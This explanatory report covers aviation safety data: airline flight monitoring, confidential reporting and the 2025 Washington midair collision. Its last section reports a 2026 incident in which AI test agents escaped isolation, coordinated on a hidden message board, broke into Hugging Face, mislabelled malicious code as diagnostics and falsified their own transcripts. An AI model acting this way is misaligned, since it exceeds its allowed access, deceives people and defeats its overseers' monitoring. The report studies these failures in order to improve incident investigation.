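Suppose an airline wants to find unstable approaches, in which an aircraft comes in too fast or too steeply, or is not properly set up to land. On a standard three-degree slope, an aircraft loses about 318 feet per nautical mile, so at 140 knots, or 2.33 nautical miles a minute, it descends at about 740 feet a minute. The airline flags any aircraft below 1,000 feet that is descending faster than 1,000 feet a minute and flying more than 15 knots above its target speed.

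An aircraft with a target speed of 140 knots passes 700 feet at 162 knots, descending at 1,250 feet a minute. At that rate it would reach the ground in 34 seconds. The software flags the flight, and the team confirms that the sensors were working. The gatekeeper calls the captain, who explains that controllers kept the aircraft high until late in the approach.

One flight doesn't show whether this is a wider problem, so the airline counts a year's confirmed events and calculates the rate per 1,000 landings.

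| Where the aircraft landed | Landings | Unstable approaches | Rate per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hillside airport, from the east | 1,200 | 30 | 25.0 |
| Hillside airport, from the west | 1,500 | 6 | 4.0 |
| The airline's main hub | 15,000 | 75 | 5.0 |
| All other airports | 42,300 | 129 | 3.0 |
| Total | 60,000 | 240 | 4.0 |

Landings from the east at the hillside airport have a much higher rate of unstable approaches than landings at the hub, which has the most in total because it handles far more landings. At the airline's average rate, 1,200 landings would produce about five unstable approaches, so 30 is very unlikely to be chance. Landings from the west on the same strip have an ordinary rate, which suggests that the cause is the eastern approach path.

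The gatekeeper can check, without naming anyone, whether the same few pilots flew most of the 30 approaches. If 28 different captains flew them, individual bad habits are an unlikely explanation, and the captain's account looks more plausible. Suppose controllers keep an aircraft at 4,000 feet above the runway until it is eight nautical miles away. The crew then has to descend 500 feet per nautical mile instead of 318, or about 1,330 feet a minute at 160 knots.

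The airline could ask controllers to allow an earlier descent, and warn its pilots in the meantime. If the rate fell to about 4 over the next year, the change would probably have worked. If it stayed near 25, the airline would have to look for another cause.

### Pooling the data and protecting it

At the same rate, an airline with only 40 landings a year from the east would expect one unstable approach and would probably see no pattern. Airlines can solve this problem by comparing results directly or through trade associations. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, American airlines also contribute to a shared system called ASIAS, in which analysts combine flight data with written safety reports. The FAA spent about ten years working out legal protections with airlines and pilots' unions before it issued its 2004 guidance.

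The main protection is an FAA rule, *Flight Operational Quality Assurance Program* (2001). If the FAA has approved an airline's programme, it will not use the data for enforcement against the airline or its employees, except over criminal or deliberate acts. In return, the airline must give the agency summaries with identifying details removed. Under the 2004 guidance, the airline briefs FAA officials at least quarterly on trends and what it is doing about them. Under the FAA's *Designation of Flight Operational Quality Assurance Information as Protected from Public Disclosure* (2022), the agency does not release the information it receives to the public.

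The FAA can withdraw its approval if an airline makes too little effort to correct a dangerous trend. This condition is sensible because an airline could otherwise collect warnings, ignore them and remain protected. The secrecy still has a drawback, since passengers can't find out which airlines have the most unstable approaches.

The protection also has gaps, since the FAA cannot stop a court from ordering an airline to hand over data in a lawsuit. Lowe and colleagues describe two American cases from the 1990s in which courts rejected an airline's claim that voluntarily collected safety data was covered by a privilege for self-criticism. But one of the courts recognised a new, limited privilege and let the airline withhold the data.

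Lowe and colleagues also surveyed 83 pilots in an FAA flying unit that had its own monitoring programme. About 45 per cent worried that the FAA would use the data for enforcement, although the rule forbade this. A similar share worried about discipline, despite strong protections in their unit. The researchers suggest pilots might trust the current gatekeeper but not a successor. These doubts matter because American airlines choose whether to run a programme, and a hostile union can make it harder to start one.

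### Does monitoring make flying safer?

Some of the better evidence comes from the same FAA unit. Lowe and colleagues analysed 5,194 flights by its Learjets between July 2006 and November 2010. Every few months the unit sent its pilots a bulletin that described recent events, explained the danger and suggested ways to avoid it. The researchers examined two kinds of event: descending too fast between 400 and 1,200 feet above the ground, and flying too fast below 10,000 feet.

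Both became less common over the period. Because a general decline could have other causes, the researchers removed the underlying trend and tested for a lasting change in the rate after each bulletin. The rate fell significantly after five of the 11 bulletins about descent rate and two of the nine about speed, and it did not rise significantly after any bulletin. The unit achieved this without identifying or punishing any pilot.

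The result is encouraging, but the study had no comparison group. The bulletins also tended to follow a rise in events, and an unusual rise often reverses on its own. The researchers looked for lasting changes, which reduces that problem but may not remove it. They tested only two kinds of event at one small operator, and chose ones that were common there. Rarer or more complicated mistakes might need simulator training.

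*C-FOQA Data Show Continued Improvement* (Darby, 2013) reports a similar decline in event rates among business jet operators in a shared monitoring programme from 2006 to 2011, with unstable approaches at their lowest rate in the final year. More operators joined during that time, so some of the change may reflect who was in the programme.

Neither set of figures shows how many accidents monitoring prevented. The FAA considers it almost impossible to put a value on crashes that did not happen. Fewer steep, fast approaches should mean fewer runway accidents, but this inference is based mostly on an understanding of how such accidents occur.

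Thresholds also detect only the problems someone thought to look for. If the threshold for descent rate is 1,000 feet a minute, software that counts only events will miss a fleet's usual rate drifting from 750 to 950. An airline can catch this by examining the full range of values from every flight, as the FAA recommends. But if it changes a threshold to catch something new, it may be unable to compare the results with earlier years.

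Some hazards leave no trace in flight data. The door plug on flight 1282 shifted by fractions of an inch over earlier flights, which an airline monitoring speed and descent rate would not have noticed. Even a clear pattern does not help if nobody acts on it, as happened before the 2025 mid-air collision over Washington. Flight data also rarely shows why a crew did something. In the worked example, the airline knew where its approaches were going wrong, but needed a pilot to tell it about the controllers.

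## Confidential reports and the Washington collision of 2025

Pilots and controllers can explain things that recordings don't show, but they may keep quiet if they could lose their jobs for giving an honest account. A confidential reporting scheme lets them send that account to a body that conceals who wrote it. For years, such reports and radar had revealed close encounters between helicopters and airliners near Reagan National Airport in Washington. On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and an American Airlines jet collided there, killing 67 people.

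### Why NASA holds the reports

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) has taken reports from pilots, controllers, flight attendants, mechanics and ground staff since 1976. The FAA sponsors it, but NASA runs it to protect the reporters' confidentiality, according to *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the NTSB's final report on the Washington accident. Pilots have good reason not to tell the FAA about their mistakes because the FAA, unlike NASA, can fine them or suspend their licences.

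A federal regulation bars the FAA from using these reports to NASA for enforcement, unless they concern accidents or crimes. A pilot who reports smuggling, for example, can still be prosecuted.

The FAA may still learn of a mistake in another way, perhaps from radar. Its policy is then to record the violation but waive the fine or suspension if the pilot reported to NASA within ten days of the event or of becoming aware of it. The pilot has to prove this with the part of the form that identifies the reporter, which NASA stamps with the date and returns. The waiver doesn't cover deliberate acts, crimes, accidents or cases that reveal a lack of competence. It also doesn't cover anyone the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years.

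The time limit gives people a reason to report an event while they still remember it, and often before they know whether the FAA has noticed it. The terms are similar to James Reason's idea of a just culture.

### From the cockpit to a public database

In April 2024 a pilot reported a collision-avoidance warning on the way into Reagan National. The crew were following the river towards runway 19, ready to land, when the system showed traffic about 300 feet below them and climbing slowly. The pilot guessed it was a helicopter but never saw it.

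Specialists first screen a report like this for hazards and immediately alert the organisations concerned if they find a critical one. Analysts then merge it with any other reports of the same event, remove identifying details, index it by subject and add it to a public database that goes back to 1988. NASA also issues safety bulletins, holds monthly teleconferences and publishes newsletters that companies use in training.

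A search of the database after the collision found the April 2024 report among 33 reports of close calls between aeroplanes and helicopters near the airport. Even an urgent alert from NASA would not have forced the FAA to move a helicopter route, because NASA can tell the FAA about a hazard but can't order it to act.

### Schemes run by airlines, and Britain's CHIRP

An airline can fix many problems itself, so many American airlines run their own Aviation Safety Action Program. A committee with members from management, the pilots' union and the FAA decides whether to accept each report. The report must be timely and detailed enough for an outsider to assess, and any breach of the rules must have been inadvertent. The committee rejects reports that appear to involve gross negligence, crime, drugs, alcohol or deliberate falsification. Once it accepts a report, the committee looks for a remedy.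 Nobody can use an accepted report as grounds for discipline, and the law protects it from public disclosure.

Air traffic controllers have a similar programme at the FAA, which is both their employer and the regulator. Another arrangement links pilots' and controllers' reports of the same event. The controllers' union had agreements to share reports with 35 airlines, but none with military operators, whose helicopters regularly flew past Reagan National.

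Britain's Confidential Human Factors Incident Reporting Programme (CHIRP) is an independent charity that takes reports from aviation and shipping. SuperyachtNews' *CHIRP Report* reproduces one of its maritime cases, in which a captain asked for a safety audit of a large private yacht. The auditors found manuals that described equipment the yacht did not have. Some of the manuals had apparently been written with AI tools and barely checked. The life rafts' release units had expired, and the crew had held no emergency drills before the audit.

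CHIRP published the account without naming the yacht. It added a comment on the gap between paperwork and practice, a list of contributing factors such as complacency and poor communication, and separate lessons for regulators, managers and seafarers. As a result, other crews can check their own life rafts, but guests can't find out which yacht to avoid because the account doesn't name it.

### Why reports can't give an accident rate

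Suppose two airports each handle 100,000 flights a year. Pilots report 10 of 100 close calls at the first airport and 20 of 40 at the second. Judged by the number of reports, the second airport looks twice as dangerous, although it had fewer than half as many close calls. Two people may also report the same event, and a campaign to encourage reporting could double the count even if flying became no more dangerous.

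At Reagan National, pilots reported about 18 close calls with helicopters a year through their airlines' programmes. Radar recorded aeroplanes and helicopters within one nautical mile and 400 feet of each other about 390 times a month. Many of those encounters were probably routine, so the two figures don't measure the same thing, but the number of encounters clearly can't be estimated from the number of reports.

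An absence of reports is even less informative. NTSB chair Homendy (2026) told Congress in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* that pilots in the Army brigade whose helicopter was in the collision had filed no hazard reports of any kind in the previous year. Her testimony reproduces the board's analysis. Army pilots gave investigators no reason for not filing reports.

Confidential reports are better than radar data at revealing how a hazard arises. Those from Reagan National described late warnings about other traffic, poor coordination between controllers and evasive manoeuvres on the approach to runway 33. Radar positions don't show late warnings, poor coordination or whether the pilots could see each other.

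### The collision over the Potomac

PSA Airlines flight 5342, operating for American Airlines, was arriving from Wichita with 64 people on board. An Army Black Hawk with a crew of three was flying south along the Potomac on Helicopter Route 4 for one pilot's annual evaluation using night-vision goggles. The tower controller asked the jet's crew to land on runway 33 instead of runway 1, and they agreed. The new approach crossed the helicopter route.

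About two minutes before the collision, the controller told the helicopter crew that a jet was circling to runway 33. The helicopter's voice recorder shows that the word "circling" did not reach them. The instructor on board said the crew had the jet in sight and asked to keep clear of it by eye (visual separation), and the controller agreed. CNN reported that five aeroplanes were approaching from the south in the dark and that it was not clear whether the crew were looking at the right one.

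About 20 seconds before the collision, the controller asked the helicopter crew if they could see the jet and then told them to pass behind it. Someone in the helicopter pressed a microphone switch for 0.8 seconds, which blocked the words "pass behind that". The instructor again said they had the jet in sight. The two aircraft collided at about 278 feet, half a mile from the airport.

The helicopter should have been no higher than 200 feet, but even at that height over the east bank, a helicopter would have passed only about 75 feet below an airliner on the normal descent path to runway 33. The gap shrank towards the middle of the river. The FAA could have calculated this clearance from its own chart and the runway's approach angle, without any incident reports.

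In its statement of probable cause, the NTSB first cites the FAA's decision to place the route there and its failure to review its routes and data or act on earlier recommendations. It also cites the air traffic system's heavy reliance on visual separation, the workload of a controller who was handling both helicopters and airliners, and the Army's failure to make pilots aware of how far their altimeters could be wrong.

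### What the records showed, and who held them

After the accident, the NTSB gathered the reports and data that might have given a warning. In the table, the Air Traffic Organization is the part of the FAA that runs air traffic control, and ASIAS is the airlines' shared data system.

| Record | Period | Aeroplane and helicopter encounters near the airport | Who had access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots' reports to airlines | February 2020 to October 2024 | 85 | Airlines and ASIAS |
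| Controllers' voluntary reports | January 2011 to August 2023 | 26 | Air Traffic Organization and ASIAS |
| Controllers' compulsory reports | March 2013 to March 2024 | 90 | Air Traffic Organization and ASIAS |
| Reports to NASA | 1988 to 2024 | 33 | Anyone |
| Radar positions | October 2021 to December 2024 | 15,214 within one nautical mile and 400 feet | Air Traffic Organization and ASIAS |

The airport handled 944,179 commercial flights in the period of the radar count, according to Texas Public Radio's *'There's a serious safety issue,' investigators say following DCA midair collision* (2025). That makes roughly one encounter for every 62 flights. Only 85 of the 15,214 brought the aircraft within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically. (The 85 pilots' reports in the table are a separate count that happens to be the same.)

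The FAA had no standard definition of "too close", which made it hard to compare airports or years, so these totals don't prove that Reagan National was more dangerous than other busy airports. Still, 85 very close encounters in 39 months is more than two a month, and the FAA could have counted them before the accident.

PSA Airlines had much less information. It reviewed its pilots' reports and its own flight data, but it had no access to the radar counts, and pooled figures from ASIAS arrived three to six months late. It also depended on a collision-avoidance system that tells pilots to climb or descend only when they are above 900 feet. PSA required its pilots to report those commands but not the system's milder warnings.

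This meant that ASIAS analysts could not detect the risk close to the runway, although they had used the commands to identify some risk near two bridges farther from the airport. About half of the commercial aircraft using the airport also did not store the milder warnings for later analysis.

**The Army** did not belong to ASIAS, ask the FAA for data or routinely use what the FAA published. It also did not run routine flight-data monitoring for its helicopters. An Army official told investigators that the Pentagon required such monitoring but had refused to pay for it. With monitoring, the Army would probably have noticed how often its helicopters flew above the altitude limits on the routes.

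The Air Traffic Organization had access to most of the evidence. One of its systems, which scans radar data for risky encounters, flagged 874 around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025. Reviewers classed none of them as a near midair collision, although pilots and controllers were reporting close calls during that period. The reviewers mainly checked whether anyone had broken a rule, but two aircraft could pass dangerously close under visual separation without breaking one. The reviewers did not normally look for voluntary reports of the same events.

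In 2021, the FAA also stopped adding reports to its public, searchable database of near midair collisions because of a software change, and kept later reports in an internal system.

### What the tower's controllers had proposed

Controllers at the airport tower gave the clearest warning. After a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same area in 2013, a working group of controllers proposed moving or removing the part of Route 4 beside the airport. They repeated the proposal in later years. Members told investigators that senior managers never explained why they had not adopted it.

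The group also asked the FAA to mark collision "hotspots" on the helicopter chart, including one where the aircraft later collided. The FAA refused, saying that hotspots are for ground traffic and that the specification for helicopter charts does not include them. The FAA may have read the specification correctly, but its refusal left pilots without the warning.

This evidence is harder to dismiss as hindsight than the radar counts, because the controllers named the place and the remedy years before the accident. But their group was informal, had no written mandate, and depended on managers elsewhere in the FAA to act. FAA rules required a yearly review of helicopter charts, which would have given those managers a chance to consider the route. The agency could not produce records of any such review for Washington.

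Helicopter operators could have helped, but they mostly did not know when their aircraft had set off an airliner's collision alarm. The crew of a helicopter without a collision-avoidance system may get no alert, and the FAA had no established process for telling operators afterwards. One operator that did find out changed its procedures.

Controllers were also under pressure to handle more traffic and described a routine attitude of "make it work". They used visual separation heavily and sent some arrivals to runway 33 to create space. In 2023 the tower stopped requiring supervisors to log when and why they had one controller handle both helicopters and airliners. On the night of the collision one controller was handling both, although enough staff were available to split the work.

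### The FAA's safety management and culture

The Air Traffic Organization had a complete safety management system on paper. The NTSB found the system's policy well documented but saw serious gaps in risk management, assurance and promotion. Controllers had no formal training in the system. The organization's rules for assessing hazards at individual towers did not call for involving outside parties such as airlines or the Army.

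The NTSB also concluded that the organisation's managers had failed to foster a just culture. Some staff feared retaliation for raising safety concerns, and some agreed to talk to investigators only because they had retired or soon would. The NTSB heard that managers at the tower often discouraged reports because they made the facility "look bad". At the public hearing, officials had to separate managers from junior witnesses over concern that the managers' presence was influencing the answers. The FAA repeatedly failed to give the NTSB information it had agreed to supply.

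However, controllers at the tower said they felt comfortable using the confidential programme, through which they filed 520 reports between 2011 and 2023, and felt able to raise concerns with the tower's managers. The NTSB relied on interviews rather than a survey, so it could not establish how widespread the fear was. The evidence suggests that many people reported hazards and the organisation failed to act on their reports. Boeing had much the same problem with warnings raised through its internal Speak Up channel.

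### Fifty recommendations, not 48

The final report makes 50 recommendations: 33 to the FAA, eight to the Army, five to a Pentagon board on aviation policy, two to the Department of Transportation, one to that department's inspector general and one to RTCA, which develops technical standards. The NTSB (2026) numbered them A-26-8 to A-26-57 in its letters to these bodies.

After the NTSB's meeting on 27 January 2026, AVweb reported 48 recommendations, 32 of them to the FAA. It later changed the total in the same article to 50, which AIN's *NTSB Probable Cause Cites FAA Lapses in DCA Midair Collision* (2026) had reported the day after the meeting. The lower figure was probably an early count. The board had adopted its report subject to technical revisions, and the number of findings also rose from 74 in the Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Unveils Findings, Probable Cause and Recommendations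 from DCA Mid-air Collision Investigation* to 75 in later NTSB statements. The two urgent recommendations that the NTSB issued in March 2025 don't explain the difference, because they are numbered separately from the 50.

Several of the recommendations deal directly with the failures to share and use safety information:

- The FAA should define a close encounter objectively and keep a public database of them.
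- It should tell everyone involved in a near miss promptly, while the data still exists.
- The Army should monitor flight data from its helicopters, and survey its pilots to find out why they don't file reports.
- The inspector general should audit the Air Traffic Organization's safety management and publish the results.
- The transportation secretary should work with the FAA's head to convene an independent panel on the organisation's safety culture.

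The public database would be the most useful of these to outsiders, because anyone could compare airports without waiting for the FAA to notice a pattern. Data on encounters would come from radar, so the database need not expose the pilots and controllers who file confidential reports. The panel resembles the one the NTSB had proposed for Boeing seven months earlier. This time the NTSB addressed the request to the transportation secretary, though the agency under review would still help convene the panel.

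### How the FAA and the Army responded

The FAA restricted helicopters near the airport immediately after the collision. On 14 March 2025 it removed the dangerous part of Route 4 from its charts, and the NTSB judged that the FAA's actions went further than the board had asked. The FAA also announced reviews of eight cities with charted helicopter routes, and said it was using machine learning to search incident reports for signs of risk. Transportation secretary Sean Duffy publicly asked, "How did the FAA not know?"

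By January 2026 the FAA had removed all of Route 4 and redrawn other routes and zones. It also cut the limit on arrivals from 36 an hour to 26, then raised it to 30 after a safety assessment and an increase in tower staff, according to UA.News' *US calls for stronger flight safety near Washington* (2026). In May 2026 the FAA announced that controllers near congested airports would stop relying on visual separation between helicopters and aeroplanes and use radar instead. This change addresses one of the main causes of the accident, and should help even where nobody has yet identified a route as dangerous.

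The wider reform has been slower. The FAA plans to replace its separate safety management systems with a single one for the whole agency. But in July, Homendy (2026) wrote in *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations* that "we are no closer today" to closing many of the serious gaps. She was pressing for action and so had reason to stress what remained undone, since the NTSB can't compel anyone to follow its advice and Congress had just left for its summer recess without passing a final aviation safety bill.

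The Army finished its own review in May 2026 but did not publish it. The Associated Press obtained a copy in October, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Army identifies systemic failures behind D.C. midair collision* (2026). The lieutenant general who wrote the review found breakdowns at every layer of protection but considered the two broken radio transmissions the most important factor. He or she also stressed that the tower controller could have prevented the crash.

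That emphasis suits the Army because it draws attention to the last two minutes and away from the years in which the Army collected no data. But the review also acknowledged the Army's failings and recommended a study of helicopter operations in every major city where the Army flies. An Army official said this work was under way. The Army had also changed its reporting system in 2025 so that each report goes to a unit safety officer, who must respond.

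### The National Academies review

Congress also asked the National Academies to examine the airspace. On 18 November 2026, their committee published a report with 25 recommendations. The committee agreed with the NTSB that the FAA and the Army had missed recurring risks, but it drew on the NTSB's investigation, so the two findings are not fully independent.

The committee reported with almost two years of hindsight. Its chairman, James Bagian, said the collision had revealed weaknesses in the management of risk "both prior to and since the accident", according to AVweb's *National Academies Warns of Continued Safety Risks at DCA*. The committee found that the FAA had not consistently used its safety information to spot new hazards or to check whether its remedies worked. It also found that the Army's risk assessment before the accident flight had not explicitly listed a collision with a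 civilian aircraft as a hazard.

The committee recommended that the Army consider whether routine training flights could be moved to another time, route or place, or done in a simulator. This recommendation would have applied to the Black Hawk's evaluation flight. The committee also recommended spreading airline flights more evenly through each hour. It said Congress should require a public assessment of the airport's safety and capacity before allowing any more flights there. A second report will cover earlier close calls with military aircraft.

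### The Senate bill for an independent panel

Senator Maria Cantwell and three colleagues had meanwhile proposed a panel to examine safety management across the whole FAA. Under their bill S. 3700, the U.S. Senate's *FAA SMS Compliance Review Act of 2026* (2026), the panel would include experts from NASA, unions, airlines and manufacturers, and at least five independent specialists. It would have 180 days from its first meeting to report on the FAA's safety management, safety culture and handling of voluntary reports. The FAA would have to publish the report within five days, including any dissent, and publicly explain why it rejected any recommendation.

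Cantwell then drafted a substitute text for the U.S. Senate that gave the panel less freedom.

| | As introduced | Substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Support needed for a finding | A majority of appointed members | Two-thirds of appointed members |
| Interviews with FAA staff | Whenever the panel considers them necessary | Only with the FAA Administrator's approval as well |
| Records | Relevant records the FAA holds | Relevant records the FAA created |
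| Progress briefings to Congress | Every 90 days, with no end date | Every 90 days for two years |

The change to interviews is the most damaging. The Administrator, who would already appoint the members, could also decide which employees they interviewed, and some staff at the agency had waited until retirement to talk to investigators. The limit on records could exclude data from an airline or the Army even if the FAA had a copy. A two-thirds threshold might give the findings more weight, but it would also make blunt findings easier to block.

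It is unclear whether the bill advanced beyond these drafts. The House and the Senate had passed different aviation safety bills and were still negotiating a compromise in November 2026, including a requirement that aircraft carry equipment showing pilots nearby traffic. The transportation secretary could act without Congress to convene the narrower panel that the NTSB recommended.

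## How AI developers recorded and investigated their incidents in 2026

The FAA had years of evidence about Reagan National before the collision. OpenAI also had warnings in its records before July 2026, when AI agents it was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. An agent is an AI model that uses software tools to carry out a task in steps. OpenAI logged most of what these agents did, including the reasoning they wrote as they worked, but connected them to the break-in only after Hugging Face announced it.

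### The break-in and who noticed it

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) describes an incident that occurred while the company was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It intended each agent to work alone and without internet access, but some got online and exchanged messages on an improvised message board. Between 11 and 13 July, these agents entered parts of the live systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, and copied four private code repositories and some other internal data.

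About 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Roughly 95 per cent of those involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first, stopped it and published a notice, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), on 16 July. It eventually reconstructed more than 17,000 of the attackers' actions, according to the security company Elastic. eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack* reported that, at the time of the notice, Hugging Face did not know which model had driven them. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to find out whether the intrusion had affected its data.

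Two days later, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its own research systems, which the agents were also attacking. On 20 July OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and warned Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials because of the intrusion. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes this exchange as the moment OpenAI learned it was responsible.

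In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) said that its security team had discovered the "anomalous activity internally". This is a fair description of the 19 July alert, but that alert concerned OpenAI's own systems. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, OpenAI might not have noticed anything by itself. Hugging Face might still have traced the attack, because its evidence included the name of an OpenAI server.

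### Three earlier warnings

OpenAI had at least three chances to act sooner. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and noticed forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to ExploitGym and saw agents using an internal service as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

The third warning came on 5 July, after heavy activity by the agents made that service unavailable. Responders found that someone had gained administrator-level control of it. They revoked the agents' access and rebuilt the service, which also cleared the message board. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and agents had set up a new board by the next day.

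According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders handling the July outage did not know about the board or understand its importance. Responders had described it eight days earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed some signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of the signs could have prompted an earlier response. The main failure was not using information that OpenAI had already collected.

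### Dates and delays

Two other incidents from 2026 are worth considering alongside this one: access to the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and a set of breaches during evaluations by Anthropic.

| Incident | Event | Discovery by the company | Notice to those affected | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face intrusion | 11–13 July | Alert on 19 July, link to Hugging Face on 20 July | 20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI |
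| Medicare portal access | June | – | – | – |
| Breaches during Anthropic's evaluations | – | – | – | July |

A dash marks an unconfirmed date and does not mean that the company said nothing. A delay in days can't be calculated from a month alone, so the intervals below all come from the Hugging Face case.

| From | To | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Internal team sees a message board (late May) | Alert that exposed the agents' activity (19 July) | About 54 |
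| Alert about ExploitGym (27 June) | Break-in begins (11 July) | 14 |
| Break-in begins (11 July) | Hugging Face shuts the agents out (13 July) | 2 |
| Break-in begins (11 July) | OpenAI's alert (19 July) | 8 |
| Break-in begins (11 July) | OpenAI tells Hugging Face of the link (20 July) | 9 |
| OpenAI tells Hugging Face (20 July) | OpenAI tells the public (21 July) | 1 |
| OpenAI tells the public (21 July) | OpenAI's technical report (26 August) | 36 |

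OpenAI did not notice its role in the attack on Hugging Face until six days after the attack had ended, but it disclosed that role quickly once it knew.

Some of these dates are approximate. OpenAI dates the internal team's sighting only to around 26 May. Hugging Face wrote on Thursday 16 July that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week". It cut off the agents on 13 July, so it must have detected the intrusion by then. The break-in could also be dated to 10 July, when an agent tested users' exposed credentials, which would add a day to each delay measured from the break-in.

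It is less clear when other affected parties learned of the incident. On 28 July OpenAI said its agents had also used four accounts on four other services during the incident. It promised to keep notifying the services' owners but gave no dates. The agents used a customer's workspace at Modal, a cloud computing company, as one of their staging posts. Hugging Face contacted Modal about the workspace on 13 July, a week before OpenAI connected its own agents to the attack.

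### What an agent's log can contain

A log can contain four kinds of evidence. On 12 May, for example, an agent in a training run could not access a file it needed and left a note asking other agents for it.

| Part of the log | What it holds | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Instructions, documents and messages the model received | The task, which depended on the missing file |
| Action | Each command or request the agent issued | Saving a note in a shared service |
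| Tool result | What the software sent back | Confirmation or an error message |
| Written reasoning | Text the model produced while working | A remark that a note might reach others but probably would not |

The agents' recorded actions and results resemble the measurements on a flight data recorder. Their written reasoning is closer to the cockpit voice recording, because it can suggest why something happened. Hugging Face's records showed only what the agents did to its systems, while OpenAI also had the agents' tasks and reasoning.

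OpenAI's logs also had gaps. They recorded approximate start and end times for each agent's run but not the time of each action. METR estimated those times from tool results that happened to include the time. It tested the method by hiding about 139,000 known times and predicting them from neighbouring ones. Half the predictions were within about 12 seconds, but the worst was off by roughly nine hours. Some transcripts ended early, and others lost material when an agent's workspace reset to an earlier state.

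Agents had also altered some of the evidence. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent of those it examined, in which an agent had falsified a recorded command or its result. The cases it found were small and obvious tests. METR could not rule out a larger or better-hidden alteration, which would have been harder to detect.

### Why written reasoning can mislead

A model's written reasoning is generated text, not a direct record of the calculations that produce its actions. A model may act on something it never writes down, or write a justification that had little influence on what it did. The reasoning is still useful, as one 2026 case shows. Fortune (2026) suggested in July that the models may not have considered their behaviour cheating, but when METR read the transcripts, it found that agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task and then continued.

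The absence of a plan from an agent's written reasoning is weaker evidence than its presence. METR found very little text about hiding from people, yet one agent submitted malicious code labelled as temporary diagnostics to Hugging Face. This was deceptive whether or not the agent had written down a plan to deceive.

The causes may also lie in training, which an agent's reasoning may not mention. Many agents wrote that they were helping their peers. OpenAI had trained its models to work together through an approved tool, and its later review found that training had also rewarded some unapproved collaboration. Investigators can't tell from the agents' remarks how much that training contributed. They would need to study the training runs or train comparable models differently.

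Even a complete record can be hard to read. The agents wrote in shorthand, and METR sometimes could not tell what a passage meant. If a developer rewards models for how their reasoning looks, the models may also learn to write what the grader prefers, which makes the reasoning less informative. METR notes that OpenAI tries to avoid training on models' reasoning.

### Three investigators and six days

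OpenAI chose METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep such models under control, as outside investigators of the agents' behaviour, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Two people from METR and one from Redwood did the work. They took no fee but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models for their analysis.

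OpenAI set the dates the investigation would cover. OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions, including one OpenAI had requested about whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour. They excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how much security damage was done, how the behaviour arose in training, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and remedies. METR could therefore describe what the agents did, but not judge whether OpenAI had managed the risk properly.

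The investigation was originally planned to take two days at OpenAI's offices. The investigators began with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, then received about 200 more. Late on the last day, they got a copy of the message board, which had about 1.2 million entries. They interviewed OpenAI's researchers but could not search the company's systems themselves. They could not question the main research model because OpenAI had deactivated it.

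On a second visit in early August, the investigators checked whether they had enough transcripts. They took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agent that had written each one. They could find the author of only three of the 15 messages about the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered about 30 per cent of the relevant activity.

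OpenAI then invited the investigators back for two more days and supplied about 1,200 transcripts, some of which they already had. They found the exact action behind 93 of 100 random messages and the probable author of six others. METR concluded that it had a little over 90 per cent of the activity on the board. The investigators learned only on this third visit that agents had falsified parts of the transcripts, and would have missed this if they had published after the planned two days.

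The three investigators could not read all this material in six days, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. About 5 per cent of the agents under investigation had used the same model. GPT-5.6 Sol overlooked a large amount of data in one draft chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Its summary of the mislabelled code did not make clear that the label was deceptive. The investigators checked samples by hand but could not rule out that the model had deliberately misled them.

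OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from METR's report except a general description of the scope and terms. The private version had more than 100 exact extracts of reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 of them in the public version, and METR paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI cited its intellectual property as the reason for these limits, whereas aviation's rules protect cockpit recordings so that crews will speak freely. METR stated that, except where its report noted otherwise, the removals omitted nothing important to its conclusions.

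METR also acknowledged that, while drafting, its staff considered that a difficult experience might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. This affected some of their editorial decisions, but they stood by their conclusions. The NTSB has less reason to worry about this because a railway can't refuse its investigations.

A LessWrong commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* criticised OpenAI's terms and asked for access like the NTSB's, saying the law should require it for severe incidents if companies did not volunteer it. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants future investigations to trace misbehaviour back to training and test the proposed remedies, which it thinks could take weeks or months.

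### Where the accounts differ

OpenAI and METR disagree most seriously about tampering. OpenAI states in its technical report that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. METR reports finding altered results in the transcripts OpenAI gave it, which METR took to be the authoritative record. They could both be right if OpenAI's monitors use a separate log, but neither report establishes whether they do. METR did not see OpenAI's account before publication.

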